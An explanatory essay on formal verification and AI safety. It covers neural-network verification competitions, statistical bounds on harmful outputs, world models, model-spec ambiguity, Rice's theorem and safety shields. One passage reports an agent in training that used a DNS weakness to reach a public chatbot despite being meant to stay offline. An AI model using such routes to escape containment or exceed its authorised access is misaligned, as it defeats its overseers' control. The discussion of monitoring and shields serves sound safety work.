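The weights of a trained network are known numbers, so one can try to prove properties of that network directly. A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A verification tool looks for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. In the usual file format, the specification describes a counterexample, so the tool proves the network correct by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

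Suppose a small network reads a sensor value x between −1 and 1, computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and sets the speed of a motor to y = h₁ + h₂. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. There are several ways to try to prove it:

- Intervals: h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This is not enough, because the intervals ignore the fact that h₁ and h₂ are never both positive.
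- Cases: if x ≥ 0, then h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and again y ≤ 1. This proves the requirement.
- Linear bounds: for x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1 without any cases.

A network with n such neurons can have up to 2ⁿ cases. The best tools therefore compute linear bounds first and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

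*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. One long-standing set of problems concerns 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify them took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 cases and refuting it in 47. Some of these networks satisfy a property that others, trained for the same purpose, violate.

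### Which inputs a proof covers

The number of parameters (weights and other trained numbers) is a poor measure of how much a proof establishes, because the set of inputs matters just as much.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs in each problem | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to between one and all of its 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 proved |
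| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | One image, with each pixel value changed by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state in a bounded region with two to six dimensions | 6 of 12 proved, 6 refuted |

Each proof for VGG-16 covers only one picture and those close to it. The proofs for the control tasks are closer to what a specification usually requires, because they cover the whole region and show that a system that starts in a safe set stays in it. This safe set is like the set of states that remains when the algorithm for a safety game stops.

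Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but such networks are less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list several for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When each pixel value may change by up to 2/255, the network with the highest proven accuracy labels 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0 per cent of the test images that the label is correct and stays correct under every allowed change. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for the best network are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

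Language models are much larger than any of these networks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the main exact methods still work only for small networks, though it predicts that engineers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead looks for correspondences between automata and transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

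A user also has to trust the tool. In the competition, a result that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported that it had verified all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool verified more than 123. The people who set these problems had removed any with known counterexamples, so a false result would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems. Two better-known tools gave 94 and 58 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one.

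Rounding can also cause errors, because many of the tools model the network with exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with finitely many digits. When an output is very close to the limit, the deployed network can therefore violate a condition it was proved to satisfy.

Anyone can check a derivation in first-order logic line by line, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal. With checkable proofs, users could verify a tool's answers without considering who wrote the tool or how. This would help with Vibecheck, the second-place tool. The language model Claude wrote most of its code in two months, and the competition found no errors in its answers.

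### How far testing can bound the failure rate

If no one can prove that an agent has a property, engineers can still test for it. Suppose the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with the same unknown probability p. If p were 0.001 or more, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be at most about 0.05. So after 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can state with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 0.001. The 95 per cent means that this method gives a false bound at most one time in twenty.

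A failure rate of 0.001 means about 1,000 failures in a million uses. After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply a standard interval of this kind, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Its two-sided form gives a slightly higher upper bound, about 0.0012 for 3,000 clean trials at the same confidence. In one example, they sampled answers to the same prompt at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the word choice is, and found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0. The bound for one temperature does not apply to the other, even though the weights and the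 prompt are the same.

The trials also have to resemble the tasks the agent meets in use. Suppose one task in a hundred is of a kind the tests left out, and the agent fails all of these. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.01, ten times the bound, even if it passed every test. Users who deliberately look for failures make the difference between the failure rates in testing and in use larger. The trials are also not independent if the agent remembers earlier ones and behaves differently because of them.

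Sampling is a poor way to show that a rare failure is possible. For language models, a better method is to find a harmful answer and calculate its probability. The model builds an answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer of 20 tokens that each have probability 0.5 has a probability of about one in a million. The total probability of harmful answers must be at least as high as the probability of any one of them. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers by steering the model towards harmful tokens. The steering is a heuristic, but the resulting lower bound is certain because it does not depend on how they found the answers.

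Language models usually compute token probabilities with softmax, a formula that never gives exactly zero. If a model samples from all tokens, every possible answer therefore has a positive probability, and training cannot make the model satisfy a specification that requires the probability of a harmful answer to be zero. The specification has to permit a small probability, or the engineer has to add something outside the model that blocks harmful answers.

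### What "harm" and "authorised" refer to

A bound on harmful answers requires a definition of "harmful". Nazeri and colleagues leave this to an oracle, which may be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or human moderators. With a word list, instructions for making a poison count as harmless if they avoid the listed words, and a warning that quotes one of them counts as harmful. The bound holds despite these errors because it applies to the oracle's labels rather than to actual harm.

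A similar set of problems in the competition uses sentences addressed to chatbots, some about whether the chatbot is a machine and others about medical questions. Its designers rewrote each sentence in ways meant to preserve its meaning, converted all versions into points with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box around each sentence's versions. A small network passes if it puts every point in the box in the right class. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found a counterexample in the other 662. "Every point in the box" is a precise substitute for "every sentence with the same meaning", but the two can differ. A counterexample may be a point that does not correspond to any sentence, and a proof for the box does not cover a rewording that falls outside it.

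Proofs about physical systems also depend on a world model, the mathematical description of how the surroundings respond. In another set of problems, a network controls a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers. To keep the problem simple for the tools, the designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network trained to approximate them. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs. These proofs are about the controller together with the substitute network, so they apply to the drone only if someone also shows that the approximation is close enough.

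"Authorised" raises both difficulties. An engineer could define the predicate Authorised(a) by a list of permitted actions and prove

∀a (Does(a) → Authorised(a)).

An agent with permission to run a test script satisfies this sentence even if the script deletes a customer database. The predicate covers running the script, whereas the user cared about the script's effects.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how a world model can omit something important. Mint reports that an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, reached a public chatbot through a weakness involving DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. (The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.) A proof that the agent could not open a web connection might have been correct, but it would not have ruled out this route if its world model had no DNS requests in it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert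 after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Monitoring can catch failures of unstated assumptions, but only after they happen.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed an approach that states these assumptions openly. It has three components:

- A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
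- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may bound the probability of a violation instead of excluding it.

For the controller, the specification could be that the blade does not move while someone holds the button down. The world model would state that pressing the button makes b true, and that the blade moves only when w is true. Together with a proof of G(b → ¬w), these assumptions imply the specification. If the blade moves anyway, the proof helps locate the fault, because either the world model must be wrong, for example because a wire is broken, or the verifier must have made an error.

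Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model for the risks that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing dangerous, for example, would require a model that predicts what any DNA sequence could do to a human body, and biology has no such model.

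With a narrower specification, an engineer could avoid modeling the biology. Proving that the machine makes only sequences on an approved list requires a model of the machine alone. But someone still has to decide by other means which sequences are safe, and the machine won't make useful sequences that nobody has approved yet. The choice of specification therefore determines how much of the problem the proof covers.

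By 2026 the proposal was closest to practice for small networks in settings with well-understood physics, such as the control tasks in the competition. Nazeri and colleagues write that existing formal methods do not readily apply to language models, because the models are so large, their answers are random and their failures may be very rare. Their own bounds cover one prompt at a time, take the oracle as given and include no world model, so they fall well short of the 2024 proposal.

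### Specifications in ordinary language

Developers of language models write most of their behavioural requirements in ordinary language. OpenAI's published specification, for example, includes the instruction to "assume best intentions" and the principle that "no topic is off limits". Consistency is defined relative to a proof system, and English has none. Whether these documents are consistent is therefore undefined until someone formalises them, and different formalisations can give different answers.

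*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which compliance depends on the meaning of "factual". A parent asks for a science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, and a model supplies one that contains no false statements. The answer complies if "factual" requires only that every statement be true, but not if it also forbids omitting well-established theories. When two language models judged the answer against OpenAI's specification, OpenAI's o3 applied the first reading and accepted it, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet applied the second and did not.

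Zhang and colleagues looked for such problems on a large scale. They started from a list of 3,307 values, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value.

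In more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and in more than 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. The developers have different specifications, so these figures alone do not show a fault in any of them. Zhang and colleagues also examined five OpenAI models that share the published specification. Three language models judged each answer, and an answer failed if the majority rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

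| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among the 12 models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five different answers to a request all fail, the specification may be contradictory for that request, though five failures do not prove that no acceptable answer exists. Zhang and colleagues describe cases in which a helpful answer breaks a safety principle and a refusal breaks the principle "assume best intentions".

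The rates also depend on the judges. Any two of the three agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the scenarios with the highest disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer. Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to create conflicts, so none of these rates estimates how often models fail in ordinary use.

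A specification can also be too weak to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others offered no alternative, but the judges found every answer compliant.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that annotators and training algorithms settle what a document leaves open when they rank one answer above another. Two agents trained on the same document can therefore satisfy different specifications. Developers can remove a contradiction by stating which principle takes priority, as in "answer the request unless a safety rule forbids it", but they then have to say precisely what each safety rule forbids.

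### Rice's theorem and the certification of every system

Gumbau Mezquita argued in June 2026 that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly capable AI systems in general. His argument begins with a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

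No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever acts outside its authorisation. Suppose one could. For any program k, we can write a new program that simulates k with k's own number as input and, if the simulation halts, deletes a file it has no permission to touch. The new program stays within its authorisation exactly when k never halts on that input, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

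Melo and colleagues suggested in 2025 that one could avoid this by building only finite machines that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that, by Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every safety property whether it holds in all finite configurations. But he accepts that an exhaustive search decides the question for one fixed finite system. The search may take too long, as in chess, which has finitely many positions but too many to examine. He presents this as a worst case and does not claim that every specification is this hard to check.

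Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program, but an engineer asks about one program. For a single program, either the trivial algorithm that prints "safe" or the one that prints "unsafe" is right. A given theory may be unable to prove which. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and acts outside its authorisation if and only if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that the program is safe.

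An engineer can reject every program that comes without a proof of safety, even if some of them are safe, instead of deciding whether each one is safe. Rice's theorem allows a verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". The theorem does not apply to a single pass through a network of fixed size, which always ends after a known number of arithmetic operations, but it becomes relevant again when an agent runs such a network in a loop with unlimited memory.

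Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves, and proves that under certain conditions no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve its safety. He also argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor capable of auditing a general system would itself be general and need a supervisor. The argument about supervision does not hold if the first system has to supply a proof of its own safety. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a small program that engineers can verify separately can do the checking.

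### Systems built so that a proof is possible

Sometimes engineers can arrange a system so that they do not need to understand the learned part. Suppose a network proposes at each step whether the machine should work, and n is true when it proposes to work. Instead of connecting n directly to the machine, the engineer adds a gate:

w = n ∧ ¬b.

Whenever the button is down, ¬b is false, so w is false. This proves S1 for every network, regardless of its size or how well it was trained.

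It does not prove S2, because the network may never propose to work. The engineer can add a counter c for the steps at which the button has been up and the machine idle since it last worked, and use the gate

w = ¬b ∧ (n ∨ c ≥ 100).

The machine still never works while the button is down. If the operators release the button infinitely often, either the machine works before c reaches 100, or c eventually reaches 100 and the machine works the next time the button is up. Under this assumption, the gate guarantees both requirements for every network.

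Engineers call such a gate a shield. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a shield limits the agent to what the shield's own language can express. He makes a similar objection to designs that require a proof before each action, because the agent then cannot take a safe action whose proof is too long. If the agent can rewrite itself, the engineer must also prevent it from changing the shield, or the proof will no longer describe the running system.

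A shield for the controller needs only one wire from the button. A shield for a software agent would have to compare each action with a list of what the user has authorised. An instruction such as "fix the failing tests" doesn't contain that list, so someone has to write it before anything can be proved. If the list is too short, the agent will keep stopping to ask for permission. If it is too long, the agent can do things the user never meant to allow and still satisfy the proven requirement.
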